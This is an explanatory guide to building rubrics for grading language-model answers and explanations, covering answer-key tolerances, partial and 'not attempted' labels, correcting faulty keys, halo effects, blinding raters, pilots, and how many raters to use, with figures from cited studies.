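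Haas and colleagues replaced the general rule about significant figures with an acceptable range in the answer key for each numerical question. They required an exact match for counts up to 50 and for quantities that are exact by nature. They allowed about 1% either way for most values between 51 and 10,000, and about 5% for larger ones. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised the main score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%. The ranges can be disputed. For example, one question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578, but an answer of 2.2 million would pass.

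Units, signs and precision also need rules. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* offers a reasonable set. Its grader requires signs to match, so a loss is not equivalent to a profit of the same size, and accepts unit conversions that fit the context. If the question asks for a particular precision, the answer must have it. Otherwise, extra decimal places are acceptable as long as they are correct.

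For names and other words, the usual standard is that the answer must mean the same as the key. Jackson and colleagues accept a misspelt name if it clearly refers to the same person, and "San Francisco" where the key has "San Francisco, California". But they require version numbers and section numbers to match exactly, since version 1.5 of a program may differ from version 1.5.1. Strict word matching can be tolerable if the questions leave little room for variation. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, requires every field of the answer to match the key. On the 24 questions with free-text fields, more lenient matching would have made only 20 of the 458 wrong answers right.

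Sometimes two answers with different meanings are both defensible. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a question asking for the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is the square root of −80. One response answered "undefined", which is right for real numbers, and another gave 4i√5, which is right for complex numbers. The benchmark accepted only the second. The best remedy is to rewrite the question so that it states the convention. If the models have already answered, the evaluator can change the answer key to accept either answer, as Chandra and colleagues did for two problems.

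### Defining "partially correct"

When the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", raters have to choose one even for an incomplete answer. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?*, Henkel, Boxer and colleagues (2024) collected 1,710 answers that British schoolchildren had written to 12 short questions in science and history. Pairs drawn from 38 volunteer teachers marked each answer correct or incorrect. The two teachers agreed on 87% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, and a third teacher decided the rest. They typically disagreed when an answer contained some of the right information but left out something important or added something irrelevant or wrong. Henkel and colleagues had removed blank answers and those identical to the reference answer, so agreement on a whole class's work would presumably be higher.

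A "partially correct" label covers answers that are only partly right, but it also replaces one boundary with two, which may make agreement worse if the definition is vague. Suppose a question asks who wrote *Frankenstein*, and in which year and city it first appeared. The key is Mary Shelley, 1818, London, and a model answers "Mary Shelley, in London". If the rubric defines partially correct as "largely right, but with some shortcomings", three raters could each defend a different label. One might choose correct because everything in the answer is true and the author matters most. Another might choose partially correct because the year is missing, and a third might choose incorrect because the question asked for three things and the model gave only two.

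Conditions that raters can count work better. The key should list the required parts, and the rubric can then define the labels as follows:

- **Correct:** the answer contains every required part and contradicts none of them.
- **Partially correct:** the answer contains at least one required part but not all of them, and contradicts none.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts at least one required part, or offers an answer that contains none of them.

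The next table applies these definitions to four invented answers and shows what happens when the rubric lacks one or both of the extra labels.

| Answer | Parts right | Parts wrong | Correct and incorrect only | Plus partially correct | Plus not attempted | All four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley, 1818, London | 3 | 0 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Mary Shelley, London | 2 | 0 | incorrect | partially correct | incorrect | partially correct |
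| Mary Shelley, 1816, London | 2 | 1 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| I don't know. | 0 | 0 | incorrect | incorrect | not attempted | not attempted |

The rule grades the third answer below the second, even though both have the same number of correct parts, because a reader can see that the second answer omits the year but can't tell that the year in the third is wrong. An evaluator who finds this too harsh could allow one wrong part in a partially correct answer, and raters could still apply the rule by counting.

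Raters can mark a false statement outside the final answer under the explanation only. If a response gives all three parts correctly but adds that Shelley was 25 at the time (she was 20), the final answer is still correct. Counting the mistake under both labels would penalise the model twice for one error.

Answers that are sets are also hard to label. *CHECK-MAT* (2025) includes a Russian school examination question whose answer is a union of three intervals. A student left one out and received two points, because the method was sound and the mistake was a slip at the end. In two-part grading, credit for the method belongs to the explanation. The final answer could be labeled partially correct, since it includes two of the three intervals, or incorrect, since giving a solution set implies that nothing outside it is a solution. The second label seems better for mathematics, but the rubric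 has to state which one applies.

#### A clinical scale with three scores

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, used a more detailed definition. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and versions of GPT-4o, to diagnose 47 patients at Chinese hospitals from their admission notes. They queried the models in February and March 2025, so all seven are now old. Two physicians from the relevant specialty scored each diagnosis without knowing which model had produced it.

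A diagnosis scored 2 points if it matched the reference diagnosis or was a clinically accepted equivalent. It scored 1 point if it fell short for one of the five reasons below, and 0 otherwise. The examples are from the study.

| Reason for 1 point | Criterion | Reference diagnosis | Model's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The core diagnosis is right but lacks an essential type or stage | Diffuse cutaneous systemic sclerosis with renal crisis | Systemic sclerosis with renal crisis |
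| Overly broad term | A generic term replaces a specific one | Acute urticaria | Acute anaphylaxis |
| Misinformation | A right diagnosis comes with a wrong or unrelated one | Bilateral varicocele | Bilateral varicocele, with a grade for each side |
| Incomplete diagnosis | A clinically significant condition is missing | Acute heart failure and grade 2 hypertension | Acute heart failure |
| Overdiagnosis | The diagnosis is more definite than the evidence allows | Benign ovarian tumour | Mature cystic teratoma of the ovary |

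The two physicians agreed very well, with a kappa of 0.90. The list of reasons probably helped, although the study did not compare it with a vaguer scale. Some boundaries are still debatable. Anaphylaxis is a severe whole-body reaction, and urticaria (hives) is often harmless, so other physicians might have called that diagnosis wrong instead of too broad.

The five reasons also cover different kinds of fault. Of the 136 diagnoses that scored 1 point, 67 were incomplete and another 15 were underspecified or too broad. Most of these 82 (60%) would also count as partially correct under the *Frankenstein* rule. Ten contained misinformation, and at least some of them would be incorrect under the stricter rule. The other 44 were overdiagnoses, which are harder to classify. For example, a benign ovarian tumour may well turn out to be a teratoma, but the admission note did not justify that diagnosis.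 An evaluator who grades explanations separately could record the lack of justification in the explanation's grade.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the middle score is counted. GPT-4o, used through Microsoft's Copilot, scored 2 points on 21 of the 47 cases, 1 point on 23 and 0 on 3. Its accuracy would be 45% if partially correct diagnoses counted as wrong and 94% if they counted as right. Yang and colleagues report the lower figure as accuracy but also publish the breakdown, and other evaluators should do the same.

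### When to use "not attempted"

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They wanted to know whether a model recognises what it doesn't know, and a score that treats refusals as errors can't show that. Haas and colleagues kept the three labels, and their results for two older models show what the third one adds:

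| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% |

Claude Opus 4 gave about a quarter as many false answers as GPT-4o, but it would look worse if refusals counted as errors, with 81% of its responses marked wrong against 66% for GPT-4o. A user who can look things up elsewhere might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4, while someone who needs an answer to every question might not.

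Evaluators need a separate label for refusals whenever a refusal has different consequences from an error. *AusClinBench* argues that clinical staff can pass a declined question to a person, but nobody knows to do so when the model is confidently wrong. The label matters less if the instructions require an answer to every question, as in many examinations. Evaluators may then count refusals as incorrect, but should say so and report how many there were.

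Giving too much credit for refusals also causes problems. Jackson and colleagues subtract a point for each wrong answer and give zero for a refusal, and they note that a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36. A refusal can also be the right answer. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering over Korean policy reports, includes 10 questions that cannot be answered from the reports. A plain refusal can earn full marks on those, but it counts as a false refusal on the other 90. The answer key for an unanswerable question should be "cannot be answered", and raters should label a refusal correct if it gives that reason.

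Much of the disagreement about this label is over whether an answer is a refusal or an error. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, had two model judges sort 784 answers from a small model into correct, refusal and wrong. The judges disagreed on 102 answers, and in 50 of those cases only one judge chose refusal. Some of the difficulty arose because the model sometimes denied that the thing in question existed. When it answered that there was no US Treasury Secretary in January 2025, one judge labelled the answer a refusal. The same judge labelled the answer wrong when the model said that Ridley Scott had made no sequel to *Gladiator*. Both answers are false claims about the world, so a rubric should treat them as incorrect. "I can't find any information about that" makes no claim about the world, so it counts as not attempted.

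The same reasoning applies to a claim that a problem has no solution. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible, and the researchers counted both as failures. They also counted it as a failure when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit and returned nothing usable. Since such a case is neither a refusal nor a wrong answer, it is better to record it separately and, if the rules allow, run the model again.

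### Challenging the answer key

All these labels depend on the answer key, and experts make mistakes in keys too. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several more of their problems than it had. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Astra's answers matched all of the physicists' corrected solutions, and its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. Each undetected error would have lowered that score by two percentage points.

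Older benchmarks have more serious problems. Ansari and colleagues audited 308 cases and attributed 19 to an error by the model, 95 to an error by the grader, and 194 to a defect in the question or key. One question asked for an energy without saying which of two conventions applied, and the two give results that differ by a factor of four. After the physicists repaired 29 questions in a set of 50 and dropped one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that set rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

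These proportions do not apply to benchmark questions in general, because on four of the six benchmarks the physicists examined only questions on which the graders had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. Such an audit can find right answers that a grader rejected, but it will miss wrong answers that match a wrong key. For example, an early version of the Kazei benchmark asked for the half-life of the muon, an unstable particle, but the key gave its mean lifetime, 2.197 microseconds, instead of its half-life, about 1.52 microseconds. A model that confused the two would have received full credit. If an evaluator checks only rejected answers, corrections to the key will tend to raise scores.

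A procedure for challenging the key should therefore cover both directions:

1. Collect the suspicious cases. These include answers labelled incorrect whose explanation is labelled correct, and questions on which several models give the same answer against the key. Add a random sample of answers labelled correct.
2. Ask someone who knows the subject to work out the answer from the question and its sources, preferably before seeing either the key or the model's answer.
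3. Decide whether the fault lies with the model, the rater, or the question or key. If two experts disagree, use the same third-rater procedure as for other labels.
4. Correct the key, or add any other answer that the question allows. If the question has no single defensible answer, drop it for every model. Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because their sources conflicted.
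5. Relabel every response to that question, including those that raters had accepted, and give identical answers identical labels.
6. Report how many keys changed and how many questions were dropped, with each model's score before and after. If the set of questions has changed, also give the old score on the questions that remain, so that readers can separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of dropping questions.

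## Defining the labels for the explanation

A rater can compare a final answer with a key, but no key can list every acceptable explanation, because most problems have several valid solutions and a writer can set out each one briefly or at length. The rater also has to check every step, which is why *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) describes judging reasoning as usually harder than judging an answer. An explanation can fail because of omissions as well as errors.

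Raters often forgive a missing reason more easily than a visible mistake. In *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices*, Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016) had 43 physics teaching assistants grade two student solutions to a problem about whirling a stone on a string. Both solutions gave the right answer. One student drew a diagram and justified each step, which revealed two mistakes that cancelled out. The other wrote three lines without any reasons. When the assistants graded the solutions as a quiz, 28 of them (65%) gave the bare solution the higher mark and 10 gave it the lower one. The bare solution averaged 8.3 out of 10 and the explained one 7.1. But the explained solution contains the same three lines, so the second student may have made the same mistakes without writing them down. When the assistants graded the solutions as homework, the averages were 7.1 and 6.7, a difference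 that could easily be due to chance.

If raters only deduct marks for visible errors, a model can improve its score by explaining less. Training the raters may not fix this. *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (2021) reports that a professional development course did little to change what assistants graded on, which was mainly correct physics and a correct final answer. A general reminder to value reasoning is unlikely to be enough, so the rubric needs explicit rules.

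### What the rubric must decide

The strictest rule about truth is that every statement in the explanation must be true. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to label 237 solutions that three models wrote to 79 very hard physics questions. Any false claim about the problem, the physics or the solution's own earlier steps counted as an error, even if the final answer did not depend on it, so raters did not have to decide which error had caused a wrong answer. Models could try an approach and drop it without error, unless they made a false claim along the way. Under these rules, 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers (16%) contained an error.

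*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* gives more lenient grading instructions for IMO-ProofBench, its set of 60 olympiad-style proof problems. A complete and correct proof earns full marks even if failed attempts come before it. That seems right for proofs, where only the finished argument matters. The stricter rule suits teaching, since a learner may remember the false statement. A rubric with three labels can count an explanation as partially correct if it contains a false remark that its conclusion doesn't need.

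The labels need a separate rule for omissions. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false just because the solution failed to justify it. School examiners are often stricter. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school mathematics answers that experts had marked. One student found the correct area of a triangle but did not show how the side lengths followed from the given conditions, or why only one triangle was possible. The expert gave the answer 9 out of 14. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, acting as a judge, gave it 14 because it inferred that the student must have done the missing algebra.

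Some omissions make an explanation fail even when the answer is right. One IMO-ProofBench problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 assumed that g was linear, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. That answer is correct, but the proof would earn little or no credit in a competition because o3 had not ruled out nonlinear functions.

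A list of required steps makes omissions easier to judge. In a check of 1,000 written explanations, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) scores an explanation k/n if it gives k of the n arguments needed to show that one sentence follows from another. A single correct argument is enough to show that two sentences contradict each other, so the number of required steps depends on the question. The rubric should also name the intended reader, because a school pupil may not be able to fill in a missing step that a physicist can fill in at once.

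A valid but unexpected method should earn full credit, unless the exercise tests whether the model understands a particular concept, as with the "correct-unintended" rules in ConceptARC. Raters who rely too heavily on a reference solution can miss such methods. One model solved an IMO-ProofBench problem using a method not covered by the grading guidelines. Its main lemma omitted a condition and was false as stated, but adding the condition fixed the proof. A human expert gave it 6 points out of 7, while an automatic grader marked the whole solution wrong.

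The rubric must also specify how to grade sound work that builds on an earlier mistake. In another answer that Mao and colleagues collected, a student simplified a trigonometric function wrongly and then analysed the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14, but Gemini 3 Pro gave 11 because it credited the later steps. Some examiners give such credit, but this rubric did not allow it. In 26 of the 64 cases where Gemini and the experts differed by at least two points, they disagreed over how severely to penalise a mistake. People applied the rubric much more consistently. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two scores were identical for 82% and never differed by two points or more.

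Fluency and length should not affect the label. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) instructs a judge not to reward verbosity, repetition or persuasive language. Brevity can also impress raters. Five of the physics assistants cited the elegance of the bare solution as a reason for their quiz mark. An evaluator who cares about style can score it separately.

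Finally, the rubric must cover explanations that support a different answer from the one stated, as response C's does in the pen example. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* has raters score consistency as a separate criterion, with the lowest scores for an explanation that contradicts the answer. Keeping it separate seems best here too, because if the mismatch also lowered the explanation's label, a developer might try to repair reasoning that was already sound.

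### Three ways of labelling

#### One overall label

A single label is quick to assign, works in any subject and can be more reliable than separate scores. In *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024), two annotators scored each of 1,006 student essays on ten traits, such as coherence and vocabulary, and on overall quality. Their chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.755 for overall quality and 0.602 to 0.668 for the traits. However, the annotators had to score the ten traits first, so the result may not hold for a quick overall impression. Disagreements about individual traits may also have partly cancelled out in the overall score.

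The main drawback of an overall label is that it doesn't show what is wrong with the explanation. Two raters can both choose "partially correct", one because of a false statement and the other because of a missing step, and their agreement will look higher than it is.

Overall labels also need not be evenly spaced. IMO-ProofBench gives 7 points for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for an incorrect proof, although human experts may award any whole number from 0 to 7. The jump from 1 to 6 reflects olympiad marking, where most solutions either essentially solve the problem and earn 5 to 7 points, or fail to solve it and earn 0 to 2.

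The spacing can decide which of two models comes out ahead, as in this invented example with ten problems:

| Model | Labels | Score with 7, 6, 1 and 0 points | Score with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 correct, 7 incorrect | 30% | 30% |
| Q | 10 partial | 14% | 33% |

If the labels are evenly spaced, three partial proofs score as much as one complete proof, whereas on the IMO-ProofBench scale it takes seven. An evaluator who gives half a point for a partially correct explanation is also choosing how to space the labels, and should have a reason for that choice.

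#### A checklist

With a checklist, raters judge separately whether the statements are true, whether they are relevant, whether a required step is missing, and whether the explanation leads to the stated answer. Relevance needs its own question because a true statement may explain nothing, like the students' remark that blood flow is the same in both circuits. The answers show a developer what to repair and can reveal gaps in the rubric. Li and Ng's annotators differed by more than half a point on the clarity of the thesis in 21% of essays. When they discussed why, they found that some had given high scores to a thesis that was clear but never stated, and others had not.

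Each extra question takes time and can introduce new disagreements, especially if the questions overlap. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) has one score for whether the steps are logically structured and methodologically correct, and another for whether the logic is sound and the method is justified, so a single bad inference could lower both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* puts repetition and invented content under one heading, although invented content is a much worse fault. Some questions add almost no information. In a pilot, Yeadon and colleagues asked raters to judge each solution's coherence, but 92% of the judgements were the same, so they dropped the question.

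A checklist also measures only the qualities on it. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a list of yes/no questions about the parts of an explanation and about eight qualities, including grammar, conciseness and plausibility. Two human evaluators agreed well, with scores of 0.86 and 0.88 on measures made for this rubric. The main fault in the models' poor explanations was a lack of conciseness, which would be useful to know when editing the text. But Galvan-Sosa and colleagues point out that the rubric does not directly assess the quality of the reasoning, so high agreement on it does not show that an explanation is true.

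#### The first wrong step

Raters can instead mark the earliest step that contains an error. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LSR-BEN* to build a benchmark of 3,595 model solutions in science and logic. They marked only the first error because it is hard to tell whether a later step is itself wrong when it relies on an earlier false result. Marking a specific step also gives other people a specific claim to check.

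Raters find it harder to agree on where an error is than on whether there is one. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six raters labelled 18 solutions. On average, two raters agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error. They chose the same step 43% of the time and were within one step of each other 64% of the time.

The method also depends on how the solution is divided. A long paragraph that counts as one step may hide several errors, so Sun and colleagues had a model divide the solutions into steps of similar size. The location also doesn't show how serious an error is, since a harmless slip in step 2 can come before a fatal mistake in step 5. A missing step has no location unless the rubric assigns it one.

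For most exercises, combining the methods will work best. Raters can choose an overall label by fixed rules, mark the error that led to it, and separately judge whether the explanation supports the final answer.

### How a protocol can erase one of the four cells

Sun and colleagues excluded from LSR-Ben every solution with a wrong final answer and correct reasoning. They also excluded solutions on which the annotators could not reach a majority, and the two exclusions together removed about 15% of the data. Excluding the first group is defensible in a benchmark for programs that look for wrong steps, because annotators who found no error in such a solution may have missed one, or the answer key may be wrong.

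In two-part grading, however, responses with a correct explanation but an answer marked wrong are some of the most useful. They include faulty keys and slips like the one in response C. Suppose that, of 100 invented responses, 60 are labelled as having both parts correct, 15 only the answer, 5 only the explanation, and 20 neither. Dropping the five would raise the accuracy of the final answers from 75% to 79% and make it seem that the model never reasons well and then answers wrongly.

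A definition can have the same effect without any exclusions. None of the 83 wrong answers that Yeadon and colleagues labelled came with error-free reasoning, probably partly because a numbered step that states a wrong answer counts as a false step. To keep the fourth cell, a rubric should have raters judge the explanation only up to the conclusion it reaches and count a miscopied final answer as an error in the answer. Responses in that cell should stay in the results, even if an expert rechecks them.

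### How knowing the answer colours the judgement

A rater who knows that the answer is right may read the explanation more generously. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, where an impression of one quality affects the judgement of another. Bertram (2012), in *Evaluating students*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used to mark all of a student's exam essays in succession and noticed that his marks were strikingly similar. *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students* describes an experiment in which all the graders marked the same written work. Those who had first seen the student give a good oral presentation gave higher marks than those who had seen a poor one, and those who had seen neither gave marks in between.

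In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people work with an AI system that answered questions about short texts and was wrong half the time. The participants rated explanations of correct answers as more helpful and of higher quality than explanations of wrong answers. That fits a halo effect, but the explanations of wrong answers may have been worse.

Yeadon and colleagues ran a cleaner test with seven model judges, keeping each explanation the same and changing only what the judges were told about the answer. Telling the judges that a wrong answer was known to be correct lowered the share of solutions in which they reported an error by 66 percentage points, compared with showing them the true answer. Pairing sound solutions with a false answer key raised the share by 58 points. In 83% of the newly rejected solutions, the judge blamed a correct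 step in the middle of the reasoning. People may be less suggestible than these models, but the experiment shows how easily a rater who trusts the answer key can find a fault to match it.

The explanation can also influence the answer's score. In *MARO*, identical answers received different scores when only the visible working changed. *MARO* therefore recommends a separate check in which the judge sees only the answers.

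An evaluator can limit these effects in several ways:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the explanation first | Costs almost nothing | A rater who knows the subject may still recognise the right answer |
| Hide the key | A wrong key cannot mislead the rater | The rater may miss errors that the key would expose |
| Use different raters for each part | The rater of the explanation never needs to see the label for the answer | Someone has to separate the two parts, and more people have to read the question |

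Wrong answer keys are a concern. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

Many experts would reasonably object that they need a reference solution to find subtle faults. The instructions for IMO-ProofBench include a reference solution for every problem. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also reports that models graded physics answers somewhat more accurately when given official solutions, although every model was less accurate with a false solution than with none.

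When Yeadon and colleagues gave model judges the correct final answer, the judges' error detection rate rose by 30 percentage points for solutions with wrong answers. For faulty solutions with right answers, it fell by 8 points, a change that could be due to chance. Knowing the answer therefore did not visibly help in the cases where two-part grading is most needed. A full reference solution could help more because it also shows the steps.

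The best compromise is probably for the rater to read the explanation twice. The rater first labels it without seeing the reference solution, then reads the solution and may change the label, but only after naming the step that justifies the change. Keeping both labels lets the evaluator see how much the reference solution changed the labels.

### A model rubric

The rubric below applies these choices. For each question, the evaluator first lists the required steps as tasks, without their results, so that raters can use the list before they see the answer key.

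1. Cover the final answer where possible, and read the explanation before opening the key or the reference solution.
2. Judge what the response states. Fill in a missing step only if the intended reader would see it at once.
3. Mark each false statement or invalid inference, up to the first one on which the explanation's conclusion depends.
4. Ignore mistakes that the response itself corrects or abandons.
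5. Tick each required step. Give full credit to any other valid method that does the same work.
6. Ignore length, style and confidence.
7. **Correct:** the explanation contains every required step and no marked errors.
8. **Partially correct:** it contains at least one required step and its conclusion does not depend on an error, but a required step is missing or a side remark is false.
9. **Incorrect:** its conclusion depends on an error, or it contains none of the required steps.
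10. Uncover the final answer and record separately whether the explanation leads to it. Then open the reference solution, and change the label only if a particular step justifies it.

These rules give the four responses in the pen example the same labels as before. The next example is also invented. A recipe for four people needs 300 g of rice, and rice comes in 500 g bags. How many bags must a cook buy to serve ten people? The required steps are to scale the rice up to ten people and to find the smallest number of bags that holds enough. A model gives "2 bags" as its final answer, with this explanation:

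| Step in the explanation | Rater's note |
|---|---|
| 1. Ten people are two and a half times as many as four. | True. |
| 2. The cook therefore needs two and a half times 300 g, which is 750 g. | True. This completes the first required step. |
| 3. A bag holds 500 g, which is a quarter of a kilogram. | The bag size is right, but 500 g is half a kilogram. The conclusion does not depend on this mistake. |
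| 4. One bag is not enough, so the cook must buy 2. | True. This completes the second required step. The reader can see at once that two bags hold 1,000 g. |

The explanation contains both required steps, but step 3 includes a false side remark, so the rater labels it partially correct. The rater then uncovers the final answer and records that the explanation leads to it. The reference solution works out 75 g per person and multiplies by ten, but the response's method is also valid, so the label stays the same. The final answer matches the key, so it is correct.

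If step 2 had given the total as 700 g, the final answer would still be correct, since 700 g also requires two bags, but the explanation would be incorrect because its conclusion would depend on a false figure. If the explanation were unchanged but the final answer were "3 bags", the answer would be incorrect and the explanation would still be partially correct, with a note that it does not lead to the stated answer.

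## Choosing raters and keeping their judgements independent

The two labels call for different skills. A careful person with the answer key can often label final answers without special knowledge, provided the rubric covers units, rounding and equivalent forms. Labelling an explanation requires noticing false steps in text that reads well, so the rater usually needs to be able to solve the problem alone. If experts are scarce, they can label only the explanations and decide the occasional case where it is unclear whether an answer matches the key.

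For the Open Proof Corpus, the collection of contest proofs described earlier, thirteen expert judges graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks, an average of about 390 each. Dekoninck and colleagues chose people who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, and contacted each one personally. Not all of them were qualified to grade undergraduate problems, so the team gave those problems only to judges who were.

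Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted, and they could flag a label as uncertain. Abstaining is better than guessing, but the response should then go to another rater, because dropping it would remove some of the hardest explanations from the results. Uncertainty flags are of limited help. Judges flagged under 3% of the proofs, but when two of them graded the same proof they disagreed almost 10% of the time, so most of the disputed labels probably came from judges who felt sure.

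Training should consist mainly of practice. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how five students spent two months learning to mark the grammatical structure of sentences. Each student labelled six batches of 20 to 30 sentences alone, and the group then met to resolve the differences. Few grading exercises have two months for training, but raters can follow the same sequence with about 20 responses. These should include some hard cases, such as a right answer with a faulty explanation and a valid method that the reference solution doesn't use.

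### Hiding the model's name and shuffling the order

Raters should not know which model wrote a response. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people read a description that matched, exaggerated or understated a language model's ability, then worked with the model. Before using it, those who had read an exaggerated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. The gap narrowed but did not close after three tasks with the model, although the description made no difference to the quality of the work. These ratings were general impressions, and a rater with a rubric presumably has less room for bias.

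If the exercise includes answers written by people, raters should not know which ones they are. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that fallacious arguments received an average rating of 3.90 with a human label, 3.14 with an AI label and 3.02 with no label. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people slightly preferred AI-written texts when they saw no labels, but preferred texts labelled as human-written even when the labels were wrong. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a similar bias in model evaluators, so a model judge should not see the source of a response either.

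To hide which model wrote each response, the evaluator replaces the model's name with a random code and deletes any sentence in which the model identifies itself. Giving all responses the same formatting also helps, since a habit such as heavy use of headings can reveal the model. After grading, the evaluator can ask the raters to guess which model wrote some of the responses. If they do much better than chance, they could still identify the models despite these steps.

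The order in which raters see responses matters because a middling explanation can look better after a poor one than after an excellent one. Meadows and Billington's review of research on exam marking lists such contrast effects among the sources of bias. Raters may also become stricter or more lenient over time, and if they grade all of one model's responses first, that change will look like a difference between models. A sensible arrangement is to group the responses by question, so that raters have to learn each problem only once, and to shuffle the models within each question separately for each rater.

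### Running a pilot

Before the main grading of the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs. Roughly 35% of these proofs had two judges, a much larger share than in the main grading. The team encouraged the judges to ask about even small ambiguities, then revised the instructions to cover borderline cases.

Under the final instructions, a proof is correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7 in a contest. It may contain a small, easily fixed computational mistake or miss a special case that is easy to prove. But it fails if it calls a step trivial when it isn't obvious, leaves out long stretches of algebra, or cites a theorem that judges can't readily find online. Rules this specific are much easier to write after seeing what models do.

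Dietz's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites research by Shankar and colleagues, who found that people refine their criteria as they grade and that some criteria depend on the responses they see. A pilot should therefore include responses from every model in the exercise. If a rule changes afterwards, the raters have to relabel the pilot responses or leave them out of the results.

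A pilot can't prevent every disagreement. In the Open Proof Corpus, most inconsistencies arose because a judge had overlooked an error. Clearer instructions would not have helped, so a second reader is needed to catch such errors.

### How many raters each response needs

In full double grading, two raters label every response independently. It takes less work to have one rater label everything and a second rater label a random sample. Alternatively, the second rater can review the first rater's labels instead of labelling from scratch. The table compares the work for an invented exercise with 500 responses, in which independent raters disagree on 15% of them. One judgement is one rater labelling or reviewing one response.

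| Design | Calculation | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 500 | 500 |
| One rater, and a second on a random 10% | 500 + 50 | 550 |
| One rater, and a second who reviews every label | 500 + 500 | 1,000 |
| Two raters, and a third on disputes | 500 + 500 + 75 | 1,075 |
| Three raters throughout | 500 + 500 + 500 | 1,500 |

The 75 disputes concern a single label, presumably the one for the explanation. Final answers would add a few more disputes, most of which take little time to resolve.

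A second rater is usually worth adding. *Review of double marking research* (2014) describes an experiment in which ten examiners marked the same 100 English scripts, and moving from one marker to two greatly reduced inconsistency. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, cites a study of biology essays in which further markers brought smaller gains. The size of the benefit may differ for model evaluations because evaluators can't average two labels the way exam boards can average two marks.

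The case against using three raters throughout is even stronger for labels, because a third rater can't change the majority when the first two agree. The 425 extra judgements in the table would all go to responses on which the first two raters had already agreed, so they wouldn't change any final labels. At ten minutes each, they would take about 71 hours.

Having three people rate every item provides more information about agreement than calling in the third only for disputes. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, three people labelled each of 1,000 responses so that the researchers could check their model judges. All three agreed on 88.3% of the responses, and pairs of raters agreed on 90.5% to 93.2%. Calling in the third person only for disputes would have given the same majority labels with fewer than 2,100 judgements instead of 3,000.

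Double-grading a sample shows how reliable the labels are, but it corrects few of them. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. The other proofs had only one judge each, so if that judge overlooked an error, the wrong label stayed.

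The margin of error depends on how many responses two raters have labelled, and hardly at all on their share of the total. Ten percent of the Open Proof Corpus is about 500 proofs, but ten percent of 500 responses is 50, which would widen the margin to about 8 points. Full double grading is therefore better for a few hundred responses, while sampling makes sense for thousands. The sample should be random and cover the whole grading period, and raters should not know which responses are in it.

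Someone also has to act on the sample's results. For the Open Proof Corpus, one experienced judge coordinated the work and reviewed disagreements throughout to find out whether each came from a misunderstanding, an ambiguous instruction or an overlooked error. If a judge had many discrepancies, the coordinator discussed them with that judge. The judges also shared a communication channel. Such a channel is useful for questions about the rules, but raters should not discuss a response there until both have labelled it.

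### Why a reviewer is not an independent rater

Having a second person review the first rater's labels produces less independent judgements than double grading, even though two people read every response either way. The reviewer sees a verdict before forming an opinion, and people's judgements tend to stay close to a value they have already seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*.

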